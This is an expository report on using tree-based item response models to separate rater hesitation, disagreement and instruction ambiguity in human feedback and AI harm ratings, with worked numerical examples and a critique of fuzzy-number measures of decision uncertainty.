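# Tree-based item response models of rater uncertainty in human feedback and AI safety ratings

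## What a rating score records and what it leaves out

Item response models are statistical models that use many recorded answers to infer something that cannot be observed directly. Psychologists and educational testers developed them to infer attitudes from questionnaires and abilities from examinations. Tree-based item response models, or tree models, treat each answer as the result of a short series of decisions, such as whether to commit to a view and then which view to give. They are relevant to artificial intelligence because developers depend on human ratings, and raters are often undecided.

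AI developers use human ratings mainly in training and testing. In training, they show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They use these preference labels to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which reply people would choose, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well on the reward model. In testing, people rate how harmful each of a chatbot's replies is, either on a scale or as "safe" or "unsafe".

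Several people often rate the same reply, but the developer usually wants one result. Averaging turns their ratings into a point score, a single number that stands for them all, and a majority vote turns their labels into a single label. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, describe majority voting as the typical way to settle disagreements over safety labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two preference datasets and found that raters favoured opposite replies in about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), even board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate.

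### Three kinds of uncertainty behind one number

In a borderline example, a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the chatbot lists the combinations and names the gas each one gives off. Raters must mark the reply 1 (not harmful), 2 (unsure) or 3 (harmful).

Ana reads the reply as safety advice, then notices that it would also work as a recipe. She goes back and forth and marks 2, the middle option. This is an example of decision uncertainty, which is how undecided one rater is about one item before answering. Without that option, she would have had to mark 1 or 3, and the data would not show how close the decision was.

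Ben is certain that the reply protects people, so he marks 1. Chloe is just as certain that a chatbot should never explain how to make a toxic gas, so she marks 3. Raters can disagree completely, as these two do, even when all of them are sure.

Dev and Elif hold the same views about chatbots, but the instructions only tell them to "rate the harm". Dev judges the reply by itself and marks 1. Elif judges the whole exchange, including a question she finds suspicious, and marks 3. Their scores differ because the instructions don't say which to judge. This ambiguity is realistic. Oesterling and colleagues point out that many safety datasets contain both a user's prompt and the AI's response but only a single label. The item can be ambiguous too. If the user had asked only "what about bleach?", two careful raters could have understood the request differently.

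Four raters like Ana produce a mean of 2, and so do two like Ben and two like Chloe. The full list of ratings would separate these cases, because the ratings are 2, 2, 2, 2 in the first and 1, 1, 3, 3 in the second. But two raters like Dev and two like Elif also produce 1, 1, 3, 3, so even the full list cannot distinguish a conflict of values from a badly written instruction.

What a developer should do next depends on why raters disagree. Oesterling and colleagues recommend rewriting the policy where its wording is ambiguous, deliberating over whose views should count where values differ, and using training and quality control where raters misunderstand or misapply clear instructions. They concede that ambiguity and differences in values can be hard to separate, because someone who clarifies a rule about "offensive language" has to choose whose sense of offence the rule will follow.

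A rater may also score the same item differently on different occasions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates this variation, which can come from tiredness or distraction, from error that belongs to the item and error that belongs stably to the rater. The variation can be large. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases in which one person had scored identical or near-identical material more than once, and found that one rater had given the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In a second dataset, which rated the harmfulness of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority label for 18.6% of the prompts.

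That reversal happened because the inconsistency did not average out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Part of the gap may be a ceiling effect, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Inconsistency is also only indirect evidence of hesitation, because a person can change their rating between sessions and feel sure of it both times.

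Researchers seldom collect the data needed to separate all these sources. In *Subjective Logic Encodings*, Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025) treat a rater's confidence, a rater's reliability and the disagreement between raters as distinct quantities. They knew of no real dataset that recorded all three, so they ran their first experiments on simulated raters.

### Latent traits and the Rasch model

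Most rating data contain no direct report of confidence, so anything beyond the point score has to come from a model. Item response models start from a latent trait, an unobserved quantity such as a person's anxiety or a reply's harmfulness, which researchers infer from many answers. The simplest of them is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In a questionnaire with yes-or-no items it gives each person a position θ on the trait and each item a difficulty β. The probability of a "yes" depends only on the distance between them:

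P(yes) = exp(θ − β) / (1 + exp(θ − β))

The same statement is simpler in odds. A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, and the logarithm of the odds is the logit. In the Rasch model, the logit of a "yes" is θ − β, the person's position minus the item's, so people and items are measured on the same scale, in logits. If a person is at 1.5 logits on a scale of anxiety and the item "I worry about small things" is at 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability of a "yes" is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 0.73. When the person and item are at the same point, the probability is one half.

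If the Rasch model holds, the number of items to which a person answered "yes" contains all the information that the answers can give about θ, regardless of which items they were. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, concludes that anyone who reports an average score is already relying on this property and should check that the Rasch model fits before trusting the average.

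The model does not support reading the 0.73 as a measure of hesitation. People remember and tire, so nobody can put the same question to the same person a hundred times under fresh conditions. As Stanford AIMS Lab notes, a person's probability of giving an answer is therefore always inferred through the model rather than observed. A probability of 0.5 fits two people who both waver over an item, and it fits equally well two people at the same point on the trait when one firmly answers "yes" and the other firmly answers "no".

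### From measuring people to measuring outputs

A questionnaire measures the person who fills it in, and its items are the instrument. When people rate chatbot replies, the developer wants to measure the replies, and the raters become the instrument. Chew and colleagues make this change of roles explicit: in labelling, the "true score" belongs to the thing labelled, whereas in a survey it belongs to the respondent. In the formula, θ now stands for the harmfulness of the reply, and the place of β goes to a property of the rater called severity, written ρ:

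logit of "harmful" = θ − ρ

In this report, severity is a rater's reluctance to give high scores. The term comes from essay marking, where a severe examiner gives low marks. On a harm scale, where high scores mean more harm, a more severe rater therefore flags less content. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) use the term this way for hate speech ratings in *Rating the Raters*. Other papers use it in the opposite sense. In *VetScore* (2026), which concerns the potential harm of claims in AI answers to veterinary questions, a severe annotator is one who is sensitive to harm.

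Suppose the reply about cleaners has a harmfulness of 0.5 logits, Ben's severity is 1.5 and Chloe's is −1. Subtracting severity from harmfulness gives a logit of −1 for Ben and 1.5 for Chloe, so he marks the reply harmful with probability 0.27 and she does so with probability 0.82. A reply rated by several people like Ben will look safer than an identical one rated by several people like Chloe. Raw means therefore compare replies fairly only when the same people, or equally severe people, rated all of them.

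Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, tried to remove this effect from 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to summaries of news articles. They used the many-facet Rasch model, which adds terms for the question asked and the answer category. By raw averages, a model called T5 wrote the best summaries. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above T5, and one of them had been rated by unusually harsh raters. The new ranking is tentative because they fitted the Rasch model separately for each source of summaries, so the adjusted scores are comparable only to the extent that the separate fits are aligned. They call the work a proof of concept.

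In this kind of work, the rater's severity is a by-product, useful for correcting scores and for spotting raters who need retraining. A study of hesitation has to focus on the rater, because hesitation is a rater's response to an item.

### What an ordered model makes of "unsure"

The formulas so far allow two answers. With "not harmful", "unsure" and "harmful", the usual choice is an ordered model, in which all the categories lie in order along one trait. A common version applies the Rasch idea to each pair of neighbouring categories and gives each step a threshold τ:

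log [P(unsure) / P(not harmful)] = θ − ρ − τ₁

log [P(harmful) / P(unsure)] = θ − ρ − τ₂

A threshold is the point at which the two neighbouring answers are equally likely. With thresholds at −1 and 1 and a rater of severity 0, the model gives these probabilities:

| Harmfulness of the reply (logits) | Not harmful | Unsure | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
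| 2 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

"Unsure" is most likely in the middle row and less likely in the rows on either side. The model therefore uses an "unsure" rating only to move its estimate of the reply towards the middle of the harm scale. This treats "unsure" as a middling amount of harmfulness, much as "warm" lies between "cold" and "hot".

An ordered model treats "unsure" as a middle level of harmfulness, which is sometimes right. Raters may all find a mildly insulting joke somewhat harmful and choose "unsure" to convey this. But when a reply states the dose of a rare medicine, the dose is either correct or dangerous, and raters without medical training choose "unsure" because they cannot tell which. The model then rates the reply as about as harmful as the joke, although nobody believes it is moderately harmful.

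Refinements of the ordered model weaken the link between an "unsure" rating and harmfulness, but they don't remove it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish let each rater have separate thresholds, which captures the habit of staying near the centre of the scale. A rater with thresholds at −3 and 3 answers "unsure" to a reply at 0 with probability 0.91, so the model treats that person's "unsure" as weaker evidence about harmfulness, but still as evidence. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the graded response model to ratings of AI outputs. That model uses the probability of reaching at least a given category, and it keeps the same single line from low to high.

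Survey researchers face this problem with the middle box of agree–disagree scales. Some respondents tick "neither agree nor disagree" because their position lies between the two, others because they have no opinion or would rather not give one. Tijmstra, Bolsinova and Jeon (2018) argue in *General mixture item response models with different item response structures* that a standard ordered model is inappropriate for the second group, because the trait does not explain their choice of the middle box. They use a tree model instead. The same person can also use the box in both ways. In *Modeling Within- and Between-Person Differences in the Use of the Middle Category*, Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2025) give the example of a respondent who is neutral on one item and lacks the background knowledge to answer another.

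### Three assumptions

The Rasch and ordered models rest on assumptions that ratings of AI outputs can easily break. The single-trait assumption is that all the items "measure a single underlying construct" (*DRIVE-T*, 2025). For harm ratings, this means one number per reply is enough. The assumption fails if raters weigh physical danger and offensiveness separately, because a reply can then be high on one and low on the other, and no single order of replies fits everybody's answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked their four questions about summary quality and found that one trait accounted for the answers fairly well, though four questions are a weak test. The check also does not show whether the 15 raters had the same idea of quality.

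Local independence is the assumption that, once the trait and the other terms in the model are fixed, one answer gives no further information about another. Ben and Chloe flag the reply about cleaners with probabilities 0.27 and 0.82, so under independence both flag it with probability 0.27 × 0.82, or about 0.22. If both had just read the same news story about a poisoning, they would flag it together more often than that. Questions that share material also violate the assumption, and so can a rater whose first answer about a reply influences the next. The model then treats overlapping evidence as independent, so its estimates look more precise than they are.

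Invariance requires the parameters to mean the same thing for all raters. Tijmstra and colleagues distinguish two ways this can fail. In the milder case, groups need different item parameters within the same kind of model. The deeper failure occurs when people reach their answers by different processes, so they need models with different structures. Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate the problem with the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Repeating the questions does not reveal these differences, because each rater can apply their own definition consistently.

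Dev, for example, always judges the reply alone, while Elif always judges the whole exchange. A model that assumes invariance will treat this difference as one of severity and rank Dev as the more severe rater. The error shows up only across many replies, because the two will agree when the user's question is innocent and disagree when it is suspicious. A single severity value for each rater cannot reproduce that pattern.

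## How a tree model splits one rating into several decisions

A tree model can treat "unsure" as a decision to stop before judging harm, whereas an ordered model places it halfway up the harm scale. Each decision in the tree is a node with its own person and item parameters.

The framework dates from two 2012 papers, Böckenholt's *Modeling Multiple Response Processes in Judgment and Choice* and De Boeck and Partchev's *IRTrees*. De Boeck and Partchev built on an older sequential model, in which a person passes through each category on the way to the next. They added a general framework that ordinary statistical software could fit, but did not present the individual models as new. Jeon and De Boeck published a broader version in 2016. It can handle several traits at once and variables that explain why people or items differ, according to Xue and Chen's *A Stan tutorial on Bayesian IRTree models*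 (2023).

### From a drawing to a probability

To build a tree model, an analyst draws the tree, recodes each answer as a set of yes-or-no outcomes, writes an equation for every node, and multiplies the probabilities along the path to each answer.

Take the scale with "not harmful", "unsure" and "harmful". At node 1, the rater either commits to a verdict or stays unsure. Only a rater who commits reaches node 2, the choice between "harmful" and "not harmful". The outcome of one node is a pseudo-item, which is 0 or 1, or missing if the answer's path does not reach that node. The table that converts answers into pseudo-items is the mapping matrix:

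| Answer | Node 1: commits | Node 2: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0 | – |
| Not harmful | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful | 1 | 1 |

The dash means that an "unsure" rating contributes nothing at node 2. De Boeck and Partchev use the same matrix for examinations in which students skip questions. Skipping replaces "unsure", and "incorrect" and "correct" replace the two verdicts. The tree estimates the tendency to skip and its relation to ability, so it avoids the common practices of counting a skipped question as wrong or assuming that students skip at random.

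Longer scales need more nodes. *An Overview of Item Response Tree (IRTree) Models*, teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), uses four nodes for a five-point agreement scale. The slides code the midpoint as 1 at the first node. The table below reverses this coding, so 1 means the rater chose a category other than the midpoint. The reversal changes only the sign of that node's logit.

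| Answer | Node 1: leaves the midpoint | Node 2: agrees | Node 3: strong, if disagreeing | Node 4: strong, if agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Disagree | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Neutral | 0 | – | – | – |
| Agree | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Strongly agree | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |

Nodes 3 and 4 can share one trait, a habit of choosing extreme answers whatever the question, which is one kind of response style. An analyst who suspects that people are emphatic only when they agree can instead give the two nodes separate traits.

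Each node then gets a Rasch equation. For person p, item i and node k:

logit of outcome 1 at node k = θₚₖ − βᵢₖ

De Boeck and Partchev add the item's term instead of subtracting it, so their β measures how easily an item produces the outcome. With β subtracted, θ at node 1 of a harm rating is the rater's readiness to commit, and β is how strongly the reply discourages commitment. At node 2, θ is the rater's readiness to flag content, which is the opposite of severity, and a low β indicates a harmful reply. A reply therefore has two values, one for how hard it is to judge and one for how harmful it seems to those who judge it. The reply that states the dose of a rare medicine can be very hard to judge without counting as moderately harmful.

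The last step is multiplication:

P(unsure) = 1 − P(commits)

P(not harmful) = P(commits) × [1 − P(harmful, if committed)]

P(harmful) = P(commits) × P(harmful, if committed)

The general formula has the same form. If tₘₖ is the entry for answer m and node k in the mapping matrix, then

P(answer m) = product, over the nodes k on the path to m, of P(outcome tₘₖ at node k)

The probability of a rating does not include nodes marked with a dash. On the five-point scale, the probability of "neutral" depends only on node 1, while the probability of "strongly agree" is the product of the probabilities from nodes 1, 2 and 4.

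The formula assumes local independence between nodes, so only the traits and item parameters may link them. A rater who has studied chemistry could violate this assumption. On replies about chemicals, that rater may be both quicker to commit and more likely to see no harm, and neither of the rater's two general traits captures the connection. In *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, a tutorial for the R programming language, Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger (2026) warn that such links can make a trait seem to matter more at the first node than at later ones.

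### Two raters with the same average

Suppose that two raters judge the same reply. Rater A has a logit of 1.5 at node 1 and Rater B has a logit of −0.5. Both have a logit of 0 at node 2, so either of them, having committed, is equally likely to choose "harmful" or "not harmful". Rater A commits with probability exp(1.5) / (1 + exp(1.5)), which is 0.82, and Rater B with probability 0.38. Splitting those figures in half gives the verdicts:

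| | Node 1 logit | Node 2 logit | Unsure | Harmful | Not harmful | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Rater B | −0.5 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |

If "not harmful" is scored as 0, "unsure" as 1 and "harmful" as 2, both raters have a mean score of exactly 1, because a logit of 0 at node 2 makes "harmful" and "not harmful" equally likely when a rater reaches a verdict. A developer who saw only the means would treat the two raters as interchangeable, although A reaches a verdict on about four in five replies like this one and B on fewer than two in five.

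Treating the spread of the scores as a sign of uncertainty would make matters worse. Rater B answers "unsure" more often than Rater A, but B's scores have a standard deviation of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for A's. B's scores vary less because "unsure" is in the middle of the scale.

An ordered model can reproduce both rows of the table if each rater has separate thresholds, so ratings of one reply are not enough to tell which model is better. The models' predictions differ for a much more harmful reply, where the odds of "harmful" against "not harmful" are about 55 to 1 (a logit of 4 at node 2) and node 1 is unchanged. In the tree, Rater B still answers "unsure" with probability 0.62. In the ordered model, with the thresholds that matched B's first row, the probability falls to 0.30, because moving a reply towards the harmful end also moves it away from the middle. The tree's prediction fits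 a rater who leaves all medical questions to doctors, while the ordered model's prediction fits one who hesitates only over mild cases. A tree can also represent the second rater if the clearer reply has a lower β at node 1.

Ordered models with extra terms for response styles can do much of what tree models do. Meiser and colleagues fitted one such model and a tree model to 477 people's answers to eight questions about how well they monitor their own thinking. The two models' trait estimates correlated at 0.997 for one trait and 0.993 for the other. Meiser and colleagues suggest the ordered model for researchers who only want corrected trait scores, and the tree model for those who want to study the decisions behind the answers. The six-point scale ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no middle option, so the close match may not extend to scales on which people can answer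 "unsure".

### Estimating the parameters

After recoding, each node that a rater reached becomes one row of data containing a 0 or a 1. A person who rates 20 replies and answers "unsure" to five of them supplies 20 rows for node 1 and 15 for node 2.

De Boeck and Partchev fit these rows as a generalized linear mixed model, a regression for outcomes such as yes or no in which some effects are drawn from a probability distribution. Each item has its own fixed value at each node. People's traits are drawn from a joint normal distribution, and the software estimates how widely each trait varies and how strongly the traits correlate. The R package lme4 can fit this model, but only if all items carry equal weight in measuring a trait.

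Xue and Chen remove that restriction with Stan, a program for Bayesian estimation. The analyst states a prior distribution for each parameter, and Stan combines it with the data to produce a range of plausible values. Xue and Chen applied the method to 1,499 adolescents and parents who had answered ten questions about self-esteem. Stan drew 3,000 values in each of three runs. They discarded the first half of each run and checked that the runs agreed.

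The correlation between node traits can itself be a finding. If readiness to commit and readiness to flag correlate positively, raters who seldom answer "unsure" also tend to flag more content. The correlation also helps with estimation, because a rater's many decisions at node 1 then give some information about the same rater's few verdicts at node 2. However, analysts have to specify the correlation in the model, and Xue and Chen's published code draws the traits from a distribution with no correlation between them.

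This borrowing of information is a poor substitute for more ratings. Suppose Raters A and B each rate five replies like the one above, and the parameters of the replies are already known. In a Rasch model, the standard error of a person's trait is roughly 1 / √Σp(1 − p), where the sum runs over the person's answers. For Rater B at node 1, the sum is 5 × 0.38 × 0.62, or 1.18, so the standard error is 0.92 logits. Two standard errors either way from −0.5 is a range of about −2.3 to 1.3, so B might commit on anywhere from 9% to 79% of such replies. The standard error at node 2 is larger, about 1.5, because B will reach that node only about twice. The gap of 2 logits between A and B at node 1 is only 1.4 times its standard error. With 20 replies each, the ratio rises to 2.7, which is enough to tell the two raters apart.

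When data are scarce, a mixed model pulls each rater's estimate towards the average, so with five ratings each, A and B would look more alike than they are. De Boeck and Partchev note that the fast approximation in the lme4 software also understates how much people differ, though the effect becomes minor from about ten items per person. Raters who each see only a handful of replies fall below that number.

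Data can also be scarce for individual replies. If three people rate a reply and all answer "unsure", the data contain no direct evidence about its harmfulness at node 2. Meiser and colleagues had a mild form of this problem when nobody in their sample strongly disagreed with one of the eight questions. They had to drop the pseudo-item that separated strong from weaker disagreement with that question.

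In *A Monte Carlo study of IRTree models' ability to recover item parameters*, Alarcon, Lee and Johnson (2023) generated artificial answers from a tree for five-point ratings with the midpoint node first, then fitted the same tree to see whether it recovered the values they had put in. The average error in item difficulty rose from 0.09 at the midpoint node to 0.93 at the agreement node and 3.13 at the node for extreme answers. They suspect that missing pseudo-items caused the errors, since fewer answers reach the later nodes.

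Missing data does not explain their results well. It should make estimates scatter in both directions, and the scatter should shrink as the sample grows. But the errors at the later nodes were almost all in one direction, and they were about as large with 5,000 simulated respondents as with 500. At the last node, the average estimated difficulty was −1.74, while the true value was 1.58. A mismatch between how they generated the data and how they fitted the model seems a more likely cause. Meiser and colleagues also cite several simulations in which tree models recovered their parameters with little bias.

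### Which decision comes first

The analyst chooses the tree, and the choice determines what an "unsure" rating counts as evidence for. NCME's slides show two trees for a scale with "no", "maybe" and "yes". In one, the first node separates "maybe" from the other two answers, as it does with "unsure" in the harm example. In the other, the first node separates "no" from the rest, and the second separates "maybe" from "yes". Applied to harm ratings, the second tree codes "unsure" as 1 on the first pseudo-item and 0 on the second, and "harmful" as 1 on both. An "unsure" rating therefore counts as partial evidence that the reply is harmful.

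On longer scales, the first node can separate either the midpoint from the other categories or disagreement from agreement. Alarcon and colleagues note that researchers mostly put the midpoint first on scales with an odd number of categories, which have a middle category, and direction first on scales with an even number. Meiser and colleagues use a six-point scale and put direction first, so their first node separates the three grades of disagreement from the three grades of agreement. The next nodes separate the mildest grade from the other two, and the last nodes separate the moderate grade from the strongest.

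De Boeck and Partchev's method requires every answer to have a single path, so direction cannot be the first decision on a three-point harm scale. Uncommitted raters who leaned towards "harmful" and those who leaned the other way would both tick "unsure", so two paths would lead to the same answer. One solution is to offer two unsure answers, one leaning each way. Tijmstra and Bolsinova instead change the model by adding an unobserved variable for whether a middle answer was meant to be informative, which allows two paths to lead to the same answer.

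### Nodes and stages of thought

The order of decisions in a tree may not match the order of the rater's thoughts, although some descriptions of these models suggest that it does. De Boeck and Partchev write that a tree model assumes "a covert or overt sequential process". Alarcon and colleagues describe respondents who first decide whether they have an opinion, then which opinion, then how strongly to express it.

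Meiser and colleagues disagree, arguing that whether the nodes follow one another in time depends on how the data arose. A student who answers a test question and later changes the answer has made two decisions in a known order. A single rating on a scale doesn't record any such order, so they conclude that trees for single ratings have no natural order. Merhof and Meiser (2024), in *Co-occurring dominance and ideal point processes*, take the same position in a footnote, explaining that "sequential" refers to logical order and need not mean order in time. Even so, they later write of "cognitive processing stages", which suggests order in time.

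The mathematics supports Meiser and colleagues because, as Xue and Chen point out, a product is the same whichever factor comes first. The same formula therefore describes a person who settles on a strong answer before choosing a side and one who chooses the side first. This holds exactly when the chance of a strong answer is the same on both sides. If it differs, reversing the order of the decisions changes what the nodes mean, but either tree can still reproduce any set of probabilities for one person and one item.

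The meaning of the parameters depends on the order of the decisions. Suppose a rater first leans towards a verdict on a reply, then either stands by it or answers "unsure". The rater is equally likely to lean either way, but stands by 90% of leanings towards "harmful" and only 50% of leanings towards "not harmful", perhaps because letting a dangerous reply through seems the worse mistake. The answers will be 45% "harmful", 25% "not harmful" and 30% "unsure". A tree with the unsure node on top fits these figures perfectly, with a 0.70 probability of committing to a verdict at node 1 and a 0.64 probability that the verdict is "harmful" at node 2. The 0.64 differs from the initial leaning of 0.50 because node 2 covers only the answers where the rater committed. A good fit therefore does not show how the rater leaned before answering "unsure".

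A rating form can ask for the decisions in the order the tree assumes. De Boeck and Partchev describe a questionnaire about independence from friends in which respondents first choose between two opposite statements and then mark the chosen one as "sort of true" or "really true". A safety team could similarly ask raters first whether they can judge a reply and then what their verdict is. Each of the two nodes would then correspond to a recorded answer, although the thinking behind each answer would remain unobserved.

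### A separate decision or one more step

Researchers can test whether two nodes measure the same thing, whatever the order of the nodes. De Boeck and Partchev did so with a questionnaire on verbal aggression, in which 316 people answered "no", "perhaps" or "yes" to 24 items. In the tree they used, the first node separates "no" from the other two answers, and the second separates "perhaps" from "yes". If "perhaps" is a weaker "yes", one trait should govern both nodes, because people with more of it will more often avoid "no" at the first node and choose "yes" at the second. If the two decisions differ in kind, each node needs its own trait.

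The model with two traits fitted clearly better. It scored 12,378 against 12,778 on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and where lower is better. The traits correlated at only 0.39, so the three answers do not form a simple scale of aggressiveness. De Boeck and Partchev conclude that admitting one might react aggressively is different from affirming that one would. The second node may instead have picked up a response style, since some people prefer a plain "yes" to a "perhaps" on any subject.

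The size of the correlation matters as much as the comparison of fit. In a second application, De Boeck and Partchev separated fast from slow answers on intelligence tests. They again found that a model with separate abilities for fast and slow answers fitted best, but they described the two abilities, which correlated at close to 0.90, as different but not much different. For harm ratings, a low correlation would count against treating "unsure" as a middle level of harm, while one near 0.90 would leave the ordered model as a reasonable approximation.

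Meiser, Plieninger and Henninger (2019), in *IRTree models with ordinal and multidimensional decision nodes for response styles*, made this kind of test possible inside a tree. Earlier trees mostly had binary nodes, which build in the assumption that each choice is a separate decision. They allowed a node to have three or more ordered outcomes. On a six-point harm scale, for example, raters who have chosen the harmful side might have three grades to pick from, and an analyst could code them in two ways:

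| Answer | Binary node: more than slightly | Binary node: very | Ordinal node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly harmful | 0 | – | 0 |
| Moderately harmful | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Very harmful | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The ordinal node is a small ordered model with one trait and two thresholds. It will fit well if raters differ only in how strongly they express themselves, so that those who avoid "slightly" also favour "very". If many raters avoid both "slightly" and "very", binary nodes with separate traits will fit better, because a single trait cannot make both end categories less likely. Comparing the two versions shows whether a category reflects a distinct process or a further step on one continuum. The 2019 paper found that this depends partly on the response format.

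The same paper allowed more than one trait to affect a single node, and found that both the trait of interest and response styles influence the choice among categories. The 2026 tutorial illustrates this with online monitoring, which is how closely people say they watch their own performance. Its average weight was 2.96 in the choice between agreeing and disagreeing, 2.02 in the choice of a mild answer and 1.32 in the choice of an extreme one. Many earlier trees included only response styles at the later nodes, so researchers using them could mistake the trait's remaining influence for a response style.

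Hesitation may need another kind of node. In a standard node, more of a trait always makes the same outcome more likely. Merhof and Meiser developed nodes in which an outcome is most likely when the person and the item are close together, and they apply them to the choice of middle categories. Such nodes would suit raters who hesitate over replies near their own line between acceptable and harmful. Ben, who flags little, would then hesitate over fairly dangerous replies, while Chloe, who flags much more, would hesitate over milder ones. A standard node 1 cannot represent this difference because it gives each reply a single β, so the replies Ben is most likely to hesitate over must also be the ones Chloe is most likely to hesitate over.

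## Estimating decision uncertainty from questionnaire answers

A fitted tree estimates a trait for each rater at every node, but it doesn't give a single measure of how undecided the rater was about an item. *A psychometric modeling approach to fuzzy rating data* (Calcagnì, Cao and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to calculate one from ordinary questionnaire answers. The method needs no extra questions, timing or special software, so a safety team could in principle apply it to ratings it already has.

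Calcagnì and colleagues assume that a questionnaire statement such as "I am satisfied with my current work" brings back memories and feelings, from which a person forms an opinion and a small set of candidate answers. The person then discards candidates until one is left. In their account, decision uncertainty arises from the conflict between the candidates, before the person answers. The questionnaire records only the final answer, so they use a tree model to estimate how strong the other candidates were.

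### From category probabilities to a fuzzy number

The method outputs a fuzzy number. A fuzzy set gives each number a degree of membership between 0 and 1, instead of simply including or excluding it, and a fuzzy number is a fuzzy set with a single peak. In the fuzzy number "about 3", for example, 3 has full membership, 2.8 has a high degree of membership and 1 has almost none. These degrees are not probabilities and need not add up to 1.

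The calculation starts with a tree fitted to everybody's answers. The analyst puts the estimated traits and item parameters back into the tree's formula, which gives the probability of every category for each person and item, including the categories the person did not choose. Two familiar statistics then summarise those probabilities:

centre: c = Σ y × P(y)

variance: v = Σ (y − c)² × P(y)

Here y is the number assigned to a category, and the sums run over all the categories. The centre is the peak of the fuzzy number. Its precision is s = 1 / v, so a person whose probabilities cluster around one answer gets a narrow fuzzy number and a person whose probabilities are spread out gets a wide one. If the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the curve is

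membership of y = (y / c)^(cs) × ((1 − y) / (1 − c))^((1 − c)s)

Calcagnì and colleagues also report the area under this curve, which they call the cardinality. A larger area means a fuzzier answer.

Raters A and B both had a mean score of 1 for the borderline reply, on a scale from 0 to 2, so both their fuzzy numbers peak at 1. But the variance is 0.82 for A and 0.38 for B, which makes the precision 1.2 for A and 2.6 for B. On the rescaled curves, a score halfway between "not harmful" and "unsure" belongs to A's fuzzy number to degree 0.49 and to B's to degree 0.22. The areas under the curves are 0.50 for A and 0.36 for B. Rater B, who mostly answers "unsure", is the more certain rater by all of these measures.

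### Answering "unsure" and having spread-out probabilities

Calcagnì and colleagues accept this consequence and write that decision uncertainty does not necessarily coincide with choosing the middle or "don't know" category. They give a hypothetical example of a rater who picks the middle category with little uncertainty. For them, uncertainty depends on how easily a person passes through the tree, so an answer is certain if the decisions leading to it were nearly bound to go that way.

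A nurse who knows that she cannot judge legal advice will answer "unsure" without hesitation to every reply about contracts. Her answers are predictable, so a narrow fuzzy number describes them correctly. But a developer collecting harm ratings also needs to know that she could not judge the replies, and the narrow fuzzy number does not show this.

A little algebra shows how the two things get mixed. Let q be the probability that a rater commits to a verdict and h the probability that a committed rater chooses "harmful". With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the variance is

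v = q − q²(2h − 1)²

When the two verdicts are equally likely, h is 0.5, the second term disappears and the variance is simply q. For borderline replies, then, the more readily a rater commits, the less certain the method makes that rater look. For clear-cut replies the second term matters, and the ranking can turn round. The lower half of this table uses the much more harmful reply from the previous section, for which a committed rater chooses "harmful" 98% of the time:

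| | Unsure | Harmful | Not harmful | Variance | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A, borderline reply | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| Rater B, borderline reply | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Rater A, very harmful reply | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| Rater B, very harmful reply | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 4.1 |

Judged by variance, B is the more certain rater of the borderline reply and A is the more certain rater of the very harmful one, although neither rater's readiness to commit has changed. The value of q at node 1 is a better measure of how often a rater cannot reach a verdict, and h at node 2 separately shows how evenly balanced the verdicts are. The variance combines these two quantities, which the tree keeps separate.

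The fuzzy number also misplaces A's answers, because its peak for the borderline reply is at "unsure", the answer A is least likely to give. A fuzzy number of this shape has only one peak, so it cannot represent a rater who is torn between the two ends of the scale.

One problem is that the variance treats the categories as equally spaced numbers, which the tree does not. Suppose one rater is equally likely to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", and another is equally likely to answer "unsure" or "not harmful". The variance is 1 for the first rater and 0.25 for the second, only because "unsure" is numbered next to "not harmful". The variance therefore treats "unsure" as a middle level of harm, as the ordered model does.

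The companion paper *fIRTree* (Calcagnì, 2021) adds an index that does not depend on the numeric spacing between answers, the sum of the squared category probabilities. It equals 1 when one answer is certain and falls to one third when three answers are equally likely. For the borderline reply it is 0.37 for A and 0.46 for B, so B still counts as more certain, though by a smaller margin. The choice of index can change the order of raters. Someone who splits evenly between the two verdicts and never answers "unsure" scores 0.50, and so counts as more certain than B on this index but far less certain on the variance. *fIRTree* uses the index only to adjust the shape of the fuzzy number, and still takes the number's centre and width from the mean and variance.

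### Whose uncertainty the probabilities describe

Calcagnì interprets the category probabilities as how often a rater would give each answer if they could be asked the same question repeatedly, at the same time and under the same conditions. The model estimates these hypothetical frequencies from the rater's answers to other items and from other people's answers to this one.

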